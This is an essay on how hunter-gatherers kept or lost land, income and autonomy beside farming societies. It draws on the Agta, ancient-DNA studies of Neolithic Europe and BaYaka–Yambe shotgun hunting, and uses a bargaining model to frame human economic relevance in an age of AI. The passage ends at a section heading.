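# How foragers fared beside farming societies, and what their record suggests about people and AI

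## Background: losing economic relevance, and where bargaining power comes from

Foragers live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food, as every human society once did. Since the first farmers planted grain about twelve thousand years ago, farming and herding peoples, and later industrial states, have spread over most of the land that foragers used. The remaining foragers had neighbours who were more numerous and usually better armed. Some sold those neighbours game, forest products or seasonal labour and went on foraging for centuries. Others had nothing the newcomers wanted except their land.

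The *dominant economy* is the production system that feeds, arms and enriches the stronger group. A weaker group's *economic relevance* is how much that economy would lose if the group stopped supplying labour or goods. Its *standing* is its power to keep its land, its income and its say over its own affairs. The historical question is how much of its standing a group keeps after it loses economic relevance, and by what means. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because AI could take over much of the work humans do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a scenario in which human labour's share of income falls towards zero and people lose influence over the economy, even if they stay well off.

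### Foragers beside farmers

Farming began in the Levant around 10,000 BC but took millennia to displace foraging. According to *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* (Svizzero and Tisdell, 2015), foragers still occupied a third of the globe in AD 1500, including all of Australia and most of North America, though they made up only about 1 per cent of the world's people. By 2000 they made up 0.001 per cent. The gap between their share of the land and their share of the population in 1500 gives a rough idea of what farmers stood to gain from foragers' territory, at least where crops would grow.

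Foragers had decent reasons not to take up farming. Svizzero and Tisdell cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who in 2011 estimated how many calories an hour of foraging and an hour of early farming brought in. Early farming generally seems to have returned less, and it compares even worse once you count the long wait for a harvest and the risk of losing it. When an anthropologist asked a man of the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari, why he did not plant, he answered that there were plenty of mongongo nuts. Some peoples even gave up farming. Polynesian settlers on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, did so because their tropical crops would not grow there and the sea was rich in food.

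Foragers could also leave. *Hunting and gathering* (Widlok, 2020) describes moving camp as a way of dealing with other people as well as finding food. Those who quarrel split up, and nobody can build lasting power over followers who are free to leave. The same freedom gives foragers some protection against an overbearing farmer, as long as they have somewhere else to go.

### Trading partners, not relics

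Headland and Reid (1989) argue in *Hunter-Gatherers and Their Neighbors from Prehistory to the Present* that most foragers of recent times had traded with farmers for centuries, if not millennia, and that many had also planted a little or kept animals. They proposed this "interdependent model" to replace what they called the "isolate model". Popular books and much anthropology had long followed the older model, presenting living foragers as remnants of the Stone Age whom the outside world had only just reached.

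Their main case was the Agta, who hunt pig, deer and monkey in the rain forests of eastern Luzon in the Philippines. Headland had worked among them since 1962. In the Casiguran area the Agta lived on rice, and wild starch foods appeared in only 2 per cent of their meals. About a quarter of households planted anything in a typical year, on plots averaging a sixth of a hectare, and those plots yielded less than 5 per cent of the rice the Agta ate. They got almost all the rest from neighbouring farmers in exchange for wild meat, forest products and labour.

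These figures could still fit the isolate model if the trade were new, so Headland and Reid looked for earlier evidence of it. Reports from the 1740s describe Agta exchanging forest products for rice, tobacco and metal tools. They also describe patron-client ties, lasting unequal relations in which a stronger party gives food, goods or protection in return for labour or produce. The evidence for earlier trade is weaker. Archaeologists have found that people were growing rice on the edge of today's Agta country by 1400 BC, within a day's walk of the hunters, but this does not prove that the two groups traded.

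Language is better evidence. The Agta and the other forager peoples whom the literature groups as Philippine Negritos all speak Austronesian languages, a family that migrants brought to the islands around 3000 BC. The foragers' ancestors had already lived there for thousands of years, so they must have given up their own languages for the newcomers' at some point, which takes much closer contact than occasional barter. Their languages now differ so much from the farmers' that the switch must have happened well over a thousand years ago. Headland and Reid also argued that rain forest has too little wild starch to support people who have no access to crops. This is the most speculative part of the case, because it relies on what the forest seems able to supply rather than on traces of what people ate.

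Headland and Reid extended the model to the Pygmies of central Africa and to the San of the Kalahari, whose past independence scholars still dispute. In a comment printed with the article, the anthropologist Peter Gardner objected that its conclusion ignored many foraging peoples, from the Aleut to the Yahgan, and that the theory still needed testing. Headland and Reid conceded both points. They replied that they should have written "most foraging societies we know today", and named the Andaman Islanders and some nineteenth-century Australian groups as possible exceptions. Another commentator, Karl Hutterer, supported the model but pointed out that Tasmania had been effectively cut off since the end of the last ice age. Another problem is that anthropologists could study only the groups that had survived.

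A forager with a regular buyer for meat depends partly on what that buyer wants. The archaeologist Arkadiusz Marciniak asked why the Agta, who knew how to plant, had not become farmers. Headland and Reid answered that there were several reasons, but the main one was that the dominant population around them prevented it, usually by depriving them of land. When foragers are kept from farming in this way, trade can become a *dependency*, a relation that one side cannot leave without losing its livelihood, while the other side can. The Agta had to get their rice from someone else, while the farmers grew their own.

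### Labour, goods and land

A stronger group may want a weaker group's labour, goods or land. An employer needs workers who are alive, nearby and without much better options elsewhere. A trader in furs or resin needs people who know the land and can still reach it, so the trader has some reason to let them keep it. Anyone who wants to plough or fence the land needs it empty. Economic relevance, as defined above, therefore counts labour and goods but not land, because good land attracts others without giving them a reason to keep the group there.

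The historian Patrick Wolfe built a theory on this difference. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), he argued that a "logic of elimination" runs through colonies of settlement. In other colonies, according to an essay on the international-relations website E-IR, colonisers preserve the conquered society so that they can exploit it. Settlers want the land itself and intend to stay, so they tend to remove the people who live there rather than employ them. Wolfe kept elimination distinct from genocide, though it has at times taken that form. In his account, elimination both dissolves native societies and builds a new one on the seized land.

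If Wolfe is right, hard work and a willingness to adapt do little for a native group once settlers have brought their own workers. But his theory describes a tendency, and the same settler often wants both land and labor. A rancher may want the pasture and also be short of riders, so driving everyone off would deprive him of workers he needs.

How much leaders want followers also changes as land grows scarce. *Dependence* (Martin 2021) describes this change among the Tolai of Papua New Guinea, who are cultivators, not foragers. While land was plentiful, Tolai leaders recruited as many dependants as they could, partly because followers who cleared and planted a plot maintained the leader's claim to it. Then the population soared and farmers began growing crops for the world market. By the end of the twentieth century, leaders were trying to limit the number of people who could make claims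 on them. Land had become scarce relative to people, and nothing suggests that the followers had become worse gardeners.

### The arithmetic of a bargain

Economists have a simple formula for how two parties divide what they produce together. Each has an *outside option*, meaning what it can live on if it refuses a deal with the other. Let $S$ be the joint output of a forager and a farmer who cooperate, $d_F$ the forager's outside option and $d_D$ the outside option of the farmer, who stands here for the dominant economy. The forager then receives

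$$d_F + b\,(S - d_F - d_D)$$

Each side first gets what it could have had alone. The bracket holds what is left over, the gain from dealing at all, and $b$, the bargaining weight, is the fraction of that gain which goes to the forager. (This is the weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash: of all possible shares $x$, it picks the one that maximises $(x-d_F)^b(S-x-d_D)^{1-b}$.)

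Suppose that the forager and the farmer produce 100 together and split the gain from dealing with each other evenly, so $b = 0.5$. Without the other, the forager would have 40 and the farmer 20, so the gain is 40. The forager gets half of that on top of the original 40, for a total of 60. The table shows how the pair's situation changes through three changes for the worse.

| Situation | $d_F$ | $d_D$ | Gain from dealing | Forager gets | Farmer gets |
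|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Game grows scarce | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| The farmer finds other suppliers | 10 | 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| The farmer does better alone | 10 | 95 | none | 10 | 95 |

When the game thins out, the forager's share drops from 60 to 45, even though the forager's help adds as much to output as before. The two sides' combined gain from dealing with each other rises from 40 to 70, so an observer who measured only that gain would conclude that the partnership was doing well.

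Next the farmer finds other workers, or another source of meat, and the forager's share falls to 15. In the last row the two would produce 105 apart and only 100 together, so they have no reason to make a deal, and the forager is left with 10. No one has cheated or used force, and total output has gone up.

The forager's share can be rearranged as $(1-b)\,d_F + b\,(S - d_D)$, a weighted average of what the forager can live on alone, $d_F$, and what the forager's help adds to the output the farmer could have had alone, $S - d_D$. This second quantity is the most the farmer could pay for that help without ending up worse off, and it is the closest thing in the formula to economic relevance. Down the table, its values are 80, 80, 20 and 5. The last is less than the 10 that the forager can live on alone, so no payment would suit both sides. Growth in the dominant economy does not in itself hurt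 the forager, whose share stays the same if joint output rises by as much as the farmer's outside option. The forager loses when the farmer grows richer in ways to which the forager adds nothing.

In practice, trade with farmers has helped some foragers and harmed others. The Mlabri, about 300 people in northern Thailand and western Laos, have lived by foraging and trading with settled neighbours for about 600 years, and Svizzero and Tisdell count them among the foragers who have benefited from trade. But Svizzero has argued, using evidence from prehistoric northern Europe, that the raw materials foragers sell tend to lose value against farmers' food over the long run, so foragers enter the exchange willingly and cannot foresee that it will end their way of life.

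### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is force. It assumes that a party who refuses a deal keeps its outside option, but a forager facing armed settlers cannot count on that. One can try to include the threat by changing the outside options. Take the starting position again, but suppose that the farmer could seize the forager's land and end up with 55 after losses from fighting, leaving the forager with 5. Those become the outside options, and the forager's share falls from 60 to 25 even if no one fights. If seizure would bring the farmer more than 95, no peaceful bargain can match it. Wolfe's settlers are close to this case because they want the land, and the people living there add little or nothing to what the settlers expect to make from it.

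The formula also treats the outside options as fixed, but the stronger side can often set them. The farmers around the Agta did this by keeping the Agta off the land, without needing to haggle over the price of meat. The formula also doesn't explain the bargaining weight $b$, which stands for everything from patience to knowledge of prices in town. Foragers may have been weak bargainers because of practices that served them well among themselves. Widlok describes groups that consume what they get more or less at once and prevent anyone from becoming a chief. Such a group has no stored food to live on during a dispute and nobody with the authority to negotiate for everyone.

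A share of output also leaves out protection and autonomy. A patron may feed a client's family through a bad year even when self-interest doesn't require it, and the client may value that protection more than the rice. Because the measure ignores autonomy, a group that earns more each year while losing its say over where it lives would count as a success.

Law can matter as much as any of this. *Title* is a claim to land or other property that courts or officials recognise. It can improve a group's outside option whatever the group produces, because an owner may refuse to sell or charge rent. But the courts and officials have usually belonged to the stronger side. Widlok notes that in many former colonies the state regards itself as the owner of the wild animals, so people who hunt as their grandparents did are breaking the law.

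## Europe's last foragers and first farmers

Europe's evidence of foragers living beside farmers is unwritten but covers thousands of years, whereas the written record of the Agta's trade with farmers begins in the 1740s. Farmers with ancestry from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, reached the Balkans around 6700 BC but Denmark only around 3950 BC, according to *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (2024). They had foragers as neighbours for much of that time. Bones, pottery, food remains and, more recently, DNA from the bones give some idea of what happened to both groups over dozens of generations.

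### Ancestry and numbers from old bones

Europe's foragers and the Anatolian farmers had lived apart for so long that many genetic variants were common in one population and rare in the other. To estimate someone's ancestry, geneticists read the DNA at hundreds of thousands of places where people differ. They then work out which mixture of two reference groups, foragers who died before farming arrived and early Anatolian farmers, best matches the person's DNA. A forager share of 30 per cent means that about 30 per cent of the genome comes from people like the reference foragers, whether the person lived by foraging or farming.

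Children inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, and sons inherit the Y chromosome from their fathers. If a village has foragers' Y chromosomes and farmers' mitochondrial DNA, men of forager descent probably had children with women of farmer descent. Geneticists can also date the mixing. Inherited stretches of DNA break into shorter pieces with each generation, so long stretches of forager DNA in a farmer suggest that the farmer had a recent forager ancestor.

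Farmers can acquire a large share of forager ancestry even if they rarely mix with foragers. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which farmers mix with foragers at a rate of only 5 per cent at each stage of their advance. The farmers can still end up with about half forager ancestry, because the additions accumulate.

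Population sizes are harder to estimate. Archaeologists often use the number of radiocarbon dates as a stand-in, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. Geneticists estimate the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. It is usually well below the number of people alive. Geneticists can infer it from how much people's genomes match. In a small population, any two people tend to share a recent ancestor, so their genomes match over long stretches.

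### Two populations on the same land

How long did foragers last once farmers had arrived? Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, estimated this for eastern Iberia, Denmark and Kyushu, in the south of Japan. Each region covers between 50,000 and 55,000 square kilometres. They labelled radiocarbon dates as forager or farmer and thinned them out, which left 69 for Iberia, 102 for Denmark and 58 for Kyushu. They then adapted the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species. With $H$ for the number of foragers and $F$ for the number of farmers, the equations are

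$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \gamma_H H\left(1-\frac{H}{K_H}\right) - \delta_H H F$$

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \gamma_F F\left(1-\frac{F}{K_F}\right) + \eta\,\delta_H H F - \delta_F H F$$

The left-hand side of each equation is the yearly change in that population, and the first term on the right is growth. A small population grows at the rate $\gamma$, and growth slows to nothing as numbers approach $K$, the most people the land can support by that way of life. The farmers' rate, $\gamma_F$, includes immigrants as well as births.

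The term $\delta_H H F$ is the number of foragers lost each year through contact with farmers, and it rises with the size of either group. A fraction $\eta$ of them become farmers and reappear in the second line. The rest may have died from fighting or disease, or moved away; the model has no separate terms for these outcomes. The last term, $\delta_F H F$, is the farmers' losses from contact.

When farmers have filled the land and only a few foragers are left, the foragers grow at a rate of $\gamma_H - \delta_H K_F$ per head and die out if that rate is negative. If the foragers' original number counts as 1, the farmers' maximum ($K_F$) is 1.5, and the foragers' own growth rate ($\gamma_H$) is 1.5 per cent a year, the foragers survive only if $\delta_H$ stays below 0.01. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues found the boundary at roughly this value in their theoretical runs. Better harvests raise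 $K_F$, so they can cause foragers to die out even if farmers treat them no worse than before.

The researchers ran the equations with many thousands of parameter values and kept the runs whose simulated dates came closest to the real ones. In those runs, farmers typically started at about a seventh of the foragers' numbers. The table gives the average number of years from the start of contact, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets.

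| Region | Farmers outnumber foragers | Foragers disappear | Runs with no foragers left at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 (137–213) | 341 (262–424) | about 98% |
| Kyushu | 417 (315–513) | 523 (389–651) | 100% |
| Denmark | 458 (387–527) | 735 (669–795) | 45% |

The estimate of 735 years is probably too low, because foragers were still present at the end of more than half the Danish runs. In Iberia and Denmark, the number of farmers rose faster than births alone would normally allow, so more farmers must have kept arriving. In Kyushu, their number grew by only about 2 per cent a year, and the shift to farming was at first mainly due to the foragers' decline.

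The fit has serious limits. Most of the parameter ranges are wide and overlap between regions, and the model leaves out changes in climate. More importantly, the researchers considered only cases in which farmers prevail in the long run, so they assumed that the foragers would eventually disappear and estimated only when.

Tsoupas and colleagues built a second model from 67 ancient genomes found between Anatolia and central Europe. They estimated that the farmers' effective population was about five times the foragers' and that the two groups competed for only about a fifth of their resources. Even at that level of competition, five farmers would take as much of the foragers' living as one more forager, so a farming population five times as large could use up nearly everything the foragers had. The estimate of weak competition applies only to the northern part of the route, where the model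 had to allow for a long period of coexistence. About 96 per cent of the simulated histories also failed to put people where and when archaeologists have found them.

### Replacement in Denmark

For about a thousand years, farming stopped short of Denmark. The foragers there, known as the Ertebølle culture, lived in large coastal settlements and ate a lot of seafood. They got axes from farmers south of the Baltic but did not take up farming. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, suggest that the rich coast may have supported too many people for farmers to displace easily, and that these people may have known how to fight. A change in climate might later have made Denmark better suited to crops, though researchers disagree.

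Whatever had delayed the farmers, they moved into Denmark around 3950 BC. Ancestry and diet changed abruptly, with meat and crops from farms replacing food from the sea. Pollen from a lake in Zealand shows that people began clearing the old forest at about the same time. The new population had 10 to 35 per cent forager ancestry, which is high for European farmers, but most of it came from foragers outside Denmark. Local foragers contributed less than about 10 per cent of the ancestry, and only in some people, mostly those who lived after about 3450 BC.

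A few locals survived the change. Dragsholm Man, who died between about 4000 and 3700 BC, had only forager ancestry but ate like a farmer and was buried with farmers' goods. People like him may have lived among the newcomers for decades or even centuries. That would fit the long overlap in Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues' model, although the DNA gives no sign that there were many survivors. Allentoft and colleagues do not know how the rest of the Ertebølle population disappeared.

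After about a thousand years, people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea in turn replaced most of the newcomers' descendants. The local farmers contributed only 3 to 18 per cent of later ancestry. Violence and plague may both have played a part. Because the people replaced this time were farmers, being a forager cannot fully explain who was replaced.

### Fishers and farmers in one cave

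The Blätterhöhle, a cave at Hagen in western Germany, has long been the best-known case of coexistence. People buried their dead there before farming arrived and again between about 4000 and 2900 BC. In *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe*, Bollongino, Nehlich and colleagues (2013) compared mitochondrial DNA from the cave's bones and teeth with the chemistry of the bones, which reflects diet.

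The later burials fell into two groups. One had eaten herbivores, probably livestock, and had mitochondrial DNA of both farmer and forager types. The other had lived largely on freshwater fish and had only forager types. Bollongino and colleagues concluded that foragers had kept a separate way of life for some 2,000 years after farming reached central Europe. They saw no sign that farming women had joined the fishers, although women of forager descent had evidently joined the farmers. Anthropologists have seen the same pattern among recent foragers, whose farming neighbours often regard marrying a forager as a step down for a woman.

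But mitochondrial DNA traces only the mother's line. Lipson, Szécsényi-Nagy and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from across the genome in 17 of the cave's later bones and found that they came from only four people (*Parallel palaeogenomic transects reveal complex genetic history of early European farmers*). Three were farmers with 40 to 50 per cent forager ancestry, and the fourth was a fisher with about 27 per cent farmer ancestry. The mixing took place some 10 to 25 generations before they died.

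So the two groups had mixed a lot, even though their ways of life remained distinct. The evidence for 2,000 unbroken years of separate societies is also thin. The cave has no dated burials from the first thousand years or more after farming arrived, and the fishers may have been far fewer than they seemed in 2013.

Similar mixing happened elsewhere. In Germany, Lipson and colleagues found that forager ancestry among farmers rose from 4 or 5 per cent in the first settlements to about 17 per cent centuries later. In Spain it eventually reached 27 per cent. The forager DNA in each region most resembled that of foragers who had lived fairly nearby, which suggests that farmers were absorbing their neighbours. But some foragers stayed apart. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* describes foragers with no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BC.

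### The Rhine–Meuse wetlands

Forager ancestry lasted much longer in the wetlands and river valleys of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Around 5500 BC, farmers settled to the south on loess, a fertile soil of wind-blown dust. People in the wetlands kept fishing, hunting and gathering, and gradually added some crops and livestock.

Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, analysed the genomes of 112 people who lived in the wider Rhine-Meuse region between 8500 and 1700 BC. A mother and daughter, among the earliest people sampled from the period when farming was taking hold, were entirely of forager descent. Over the next 1,500 years or so, forager ancestry in the region mostly stayed at 40 to 50 per cent, whereas in most of central and western Europe it had fallen below 30 per cent once farming arrived.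 Forager ancestry stayed this high about three thousand years longer here than in most of the continent.

The farmer ancestry came mainly through women. All 43 men in the sample from the earlier farming period had Y chromosome types known among Europe's foragers, but 50 of 71 people had mitochondrial DNA typical of farmers. This is the reverse of what Bollongino and colleagues inferred at the Blätterhöhle. Olalde and colleagues think that forager communities took in farming women, who probably brought knowledge of farming with them. DNA cannot show whether the women came by choice, through marriages their families arranged, or as captives.

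The change came after 2500 BC, when people who used Bell Beaker pottery appeared in the region. They descended mostly from groups further east with steppe ancestry, and only 13 to 18 per cent of their ancestry came from the local population. Both men and women came from outside this time, unlike in the earlier mixing.

### Land that farmers could not use

Denmark and the Rhine–Meuse region differed most clearly in their land. Both had plenty of fish and game, but much of Denmark was also suitable for crops, while the Rhine–Meuse wetlands did not suit the kind of farming practised on the loess. Wetland people could take up crops slowly without competing with farmers for every field. In the bargaining formula, their outside option stayed high and the farmers had little to gain by seizing the land. There is no good evidence that the farmers needed the wetland people's goods or labour.

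Evidence from Kyushu partly supports this explanation. Rice farming took longer to reach the south of the island, probably because the soil there was less suitable for irrigated fields. The timing in the Netherlands is also suggestive, because the ard, a simple plough, arrived around 3000 BC and farming became more intensive a few centuries before the population changed. But the newcomers of 2500 BC also replaced most of the farming population of Britain, so something other than better use of wetlands must have helped them.

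Where few farmers came, foragers had time to change their way of life without being displaced. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* describes a gradual shift to farming in the Baltic region among people with little or no farmer ancestry. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports that the population around the lower Dnipro, in Ukraine, remained genetically much the same for 4,000 years, throughout the period when farming replaced foraging in most of Europe.

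### Thirty-four groups in Asia

Foragers can also decline on land that farmers do not want, and such land helps them most when it is good for foraging. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* (Padilla-Iglesias and Derkx, 2024) describes a study of the genomes of 34 Asian hunter-gatherer groups, in which effective population size fell in 27 groups after farming arrived in their region. The fall was especially large on islands and among groups that farmers had displaced into isolated highlands. Like the wetlands of the Rhine and Meuse, these highlands were often too poor for extensive farming, but nothing suggests that they had as much fish and game.

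In East Africa, the Gumuz took up farming and herding early and kept a large effective population. The Hadza continued to forage in an area unsuitable for crops or livestock, and their effective population fell sharply.

A fall in effective size could come from displacement, disease or enslavement, and the figures cannot separate these causes. It may not even mean that there were fewer people. *An earlier revolution* (2017) notes that when a population splits into isolated groups, its genomes can show the same pattern as if it had shrunk. Farmers who drove a people into separate valleys could have produced that pattern without reducing its numbers. Leonardi and colleagues also found that the gap in effective size between the ancestors of today's food producers and those of today's foragers began to open about 20,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. Farming may therefore not account for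 all of the present gap, but the earlier divergence does not explain why so many Asian groups declined afterwards.

Even an accurate population history shows only who had descendants, and a people can have many descendants while losing its standing. Foragers who married into farming villages may have disappeared as a separate people while their share of the villagers' ancestry grew. Dragsholm Man could have been an honoured ally of the farmers or a servant who ate their food, and his genome would be the same either way. In the Congo Basin, according to Padilla-Iglesias and Derkx, most forager groups have kept a fairly stable effective population size, although they became clients of Bantu-speaking farmers and gave up their languages.

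## Forest foragers and village farmers in the Congo Basin

About 900,000 people belong to the forager groups of the Congo Basin, which outsiders have long lumped together as "Pygmies". They live in nine countries and speak 17 languages. According to *Social ties in the Congo Basin* (Boyette, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2022), Iron Age farmers who spoke Bantu languages settled among them about 2,500 years ago. Other Bantu speakers had probably reached the edge of the forest at least a thousand years earlier.

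The newcomers were farmers from the savannah who did not know the forest. The historian Kairn Klieman, cited by Boyette and colleagues, argued from the history of the region's languages that the foragers' help was essential when the farmers first moved in. Some forager groups came to specialise in trading forest products for iron and crops. The foragers also took up the farmers' languages, as the Agta's ancestors had done in the Philippines. The foragers' versions then changed separately, and today no forager group speaks the same language as the farmers it deals with.

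In the colonial period, European companies and governments wanted ivory, rubber and timber. They dealt mainly with farmers, who lived in fixed villages where officials could tax them, and the farmers relied on foragers' skill and labour to supply these goods. In the 1920s, some foragers learned net hunting from farmers because French buyers wanted the skins of duikers, small forest antelopes. Some groups kept using nets for decades after the buyers had gone.

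### What each side supplies

Boyette and colleagues work along the Motaba river in the north of the Republic of the Congo, among foragers who call themselves BaYaka or Aka. The BaYaka trade with farmers every day. They bring game, honey, palm wine and wild nuts, and they work in the farmers' gardens, build houses, and make palm oil and corn liquor. The farmers give them crops, iron, salt, clothes and goods from town. Farmers also hire BaYaka healers to treat the sick or find the cause of an illness, and BaYaka masters of ceremonies to run funerals.

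Farmers have long acted as go-betweens between foragers and traders or officials. This can protect a forager who has no experience with either, but it also lets the farmer decide how much of the money reaches the forager.

Foragers who work for farmers can learn skills that they then use for themselves. Farming families own fishponds in the swamp forest, and BaYaka work there for a share of the catch. BaYaka now have ponds of their own, usually deeper in the forest, and they inherit these ponds through their mothers. They eat the fish or sell it at regional markets, and spend most of the cash on torches, batteries and other goods.

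In the Ituri forest, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), the Efe have a similar relationship with Lese farmers. The Efe were skilled hunters who supplied the Lese with meat, but when Robert Bailey and Nadine Peacock measured the Efe diet in the 1980s, they found that crops provided more than 60 per cent of its calories. Efe women earned much of this food by working in Lese gardens.

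### Could foragers live in the forest without crops?

Figures like these made some anthropologists doubt that anyone had ever lived on wild food alone in a rain forest. Headland and Reid had argued that there was too little wild starch. Bailey and colleagues, in *Hunting and gathering in tropical rain forest* (1989), searched the records of rain-forest peoples around the world and found no clear case in Africa of a group that lived without farm food. Much of the forest's plant growth is wood and leaves people cannot eat, and its game is often lean. Forest foods can also lack nutrients such as iodine.

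But foragers in the Congo Basin do live entirely in the forest for long periods, as Boyette and colleagues point out. Hirokazu Yasuoka, for example, followed a group of Baka foragers in south-eastern Cameroon on an expedition of more than two months, when they ate mainly wild yams. People have also lived in the Congo Basin for at least 40,000 years, far longer than anyone has farmed there.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. The forest broke up in dry periods, and the people who left the old stone tools lived in a mixture of forest, woodland and savannah. Today's foragers take iron blades and pots into the forest, and a good season there does not prove that they could stay all year. But the amount of wild food depends partly on the foragers themselves. When they camp, they clear trees and let in light, and yam pieces left over from cooking sprout there. They also rebury parts of the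 tubers they dig up so the plants will grow back. A count of wild yams therefore includes some that exist because earlier foragers camped nearby.

A forager who wants better terms from a farmer can go without the farmer's crops for a few months, which may be long enough for the farmer to miss the forager's meat and labour. Congo Basin foragers have often escaped bad bargains by moving deeper into the forest or finding other farmers. Some also grow food out of the farmers' reach. One BaYaka family planted a garden almost ten kilometres from the village to become more independent of the farmers there. The crops need little tending, so the family can stay away for months and still eat them.

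### Inherited partners, debt and contempt

Farmers and foragers along the Motaba treat each other as relatives by convention, which anthropologists call *fictive kinship*. The farmers are patrons and the foragers are their clients, but they describe the relationship as kinship. Children inherit the tie, so a BaYaka family may work for the same farming family for generations and act as relatives at its births and deaths. Roy Richard Grinker's *Houses in the Rainforest* (1994) describes a similar relationship among the Lese. A Lese man inherited an Efe partner from his father and regarded him as a subordinate member of his house.

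Efe women sometimes marry Lese men, and their children grow up as Lese, but Lese women almost never marry Efe men. The Efe therefore lose potential wives and mothers to the farmers and gain hardly any from them.

Debt can also keep a forager tied to a patron. Kandza, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Intergroup Cooperation in Shotgun Hunting Among BaYaka Foragers and Yambe Farmers*, mention that outsiders such as researchers and film-makers gave shotguns to several BaYaka men. In every case the man's farmer kin took the gun, and if they gave a reason, it was that he owed them something. A shotgun would have given the man his own supply of meat and perhaps cash.

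The anthropologist James Woodburn tried to explain why farmers and herders in many parts of Africa look down on neighbouring foragers. In *Indigenous discrimination* (1997) he described three forms of this discrimination: insulting stereotypes, denial of rights and segregation. He linked it to the foragers' way of life without stores or chiefs, which Widlok also describes and Woodburn called *immediate-return*. Farmers who judge a person by fields, stores and dependants see this way of life as poverty and fecklessness. These foragers also have no large organised group that could make a farmer regret an insult or a broken promise.

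Woodburn's account fits the Motaba fairly well. BaYaka and farmers there live in separate neighbourhoods, and the BaYaka store little food. But the farmers also trust BaYaka healers to treat their illnesses and acknowledge that the BaYaka know the forest far better than they do, so needing the BaYaka's skills evidently does not stop the farmers from despising them.

### Who owns the guns

Kandza and colleagues studied this mixture of need and inequality in a village on the upper Motaba, home to about 600 BaYaka and 150 Yambe, who farm and fish. The Yambe own the shotguns and buy the cartridges, and the BaYaka do the hunting. Between December 2019 and February 2020, the researchers interviewed 77 BaYaka hunters and 15 Yambe men, and Vidrige Kandza went along on nine hunts.

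The gun owner always proposes the hunt. He hands over a gun, some cartridges and usually a little tobacco, and the hunter goes out at night with a headlamp, because the light makes animals stand still. By custom the hunter keeps the head, neck and organs of each animal, and the rest belongs to whoever supplied the cartridges. When BaYaka hunt with spears, the hunter takes the same portion, but the rest goes to their community.

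The payment and the chances for concealment depend on how long the trip is. The table leaves out the hunter's customary portion, which is the same for all three.

| Length of hunt | Cartridges | What the gun owner gives | What hunters can keep in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night or morning | Up to 3 | Sometimes cigarettes | An animal |
| Three to five nights | Up to 9 | Cigarettes and alcohol | Several animals, which they eat in camp |
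| One to three weeks | Up to 75 | Cigarettes, alcohol, flour and batteries; a promise of clothes, shoes or a radio | A few cartridges |

Hardly any of the cash from selling the meat reaches the hunter. A gun owner can sell a blue duiker for about €4 and a red river hog for about €55, while a cartridge costs around €1. The Yambe also make it hard for BaYaka to earn cash in other ways. When a BaYaka man tries to sell meat he has caught with a trap or spear, Yambe buyers offer him produce or tobacco instead of cash. If he tries to sell an animal he has shot, they ask whose gun he used. One elder who wanted to buy his own gun gave a gun owner two elephant tusks to sell, and never got anything for them.

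The hunters do much better when their share is measured in meat. They never missed a shot on the nine hunts that Kandza joined, yet BaYaka often tell gun owners that they missed or that a wounded animal got away. On average they gave the gun owners 72 per cent of the animals from a hunt, but they tended to keep the bigger ones. The hunters and their families ate an estimated 773.5 kilograms of meat, about 71 per cent of the total, and gave the gun owners 312.5 kilograms.

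That figure was estimated from each species' typical weight, since nobody weighed the animals. Almost all the meat the hunters kept came from four trips, and Kandza did not observe any of the longest hunts, on which the gun owner usually comes along and hunters cannot easily hide an animal. The hunters' share of all the village's game could therefore be well below 71 per cent. Still, 97 per cent of the hunters said they accepted these jobs to feed their families, and many said they now ate mostly animals killed with guns.

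Gun owners know that hunters deceive them but can rarely prove it. One owner gave a man four cartridges and heard three nights later that every shot had missed. Then he noticed blood on the man's shirt. The owner never hired him to hunt again, but kept giving him other work, such as clearing gardens and fetching palm wine. Their relationship survived the betrayal because their families dealt with each other in many ways.

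Even if the meat is shared fairly evenly, the two groups get different things from it. The BaYaka eat their share within days, while the Yambe sell part of theirs to buy more cartridges and pay for their children's schooling in town.

### Exploitation, alliance or another kind of hunting

Researchers have interpreted the relationship between foragers and farmers in three ways. Some think farmers exploit foragers by controlling access to the market, paying them little and treating them as inferiors. The confiscated guns and the missing tusk money support this view.

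Others stress the solidarity between farmers and foragers, who have long faced colonial officials, companies and now conservation agencies together, and who support each other at births and funerals. Most of the people Kandza and colleagues interviewed would recognise this description, since both Yambe and BaYaka described shotgun hunting as a division of labour. Solidarity explains why ties outlast quarrels, but it is hard to reconcile with the Yambe's efforts to keep BaYaka away from cash.

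A third group of researchers reports that foragers see themselves as hunters of farmers' goods. On this view, a patron is one more source of food, and a forager skillfully exploits him and leaves when the returns fall. The hidden duikers fit this view well. So does the large number of possible patrons, since many Yambe can claim the same BaYaka man as kin and he can often choose which of them to work for.

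All three accounts are true of this village, and they describe different parts of the bargain. Farmers set the price in money, while foragers have some control over how much of the meat they hand over and whether they come back. That control depends on having a forest to go to, which is their outside option in the bargaining formula. A farmer who learned to hunt well could weaken that control, but so far the greater threat has come from people outside the village.

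### Loggers and rangers

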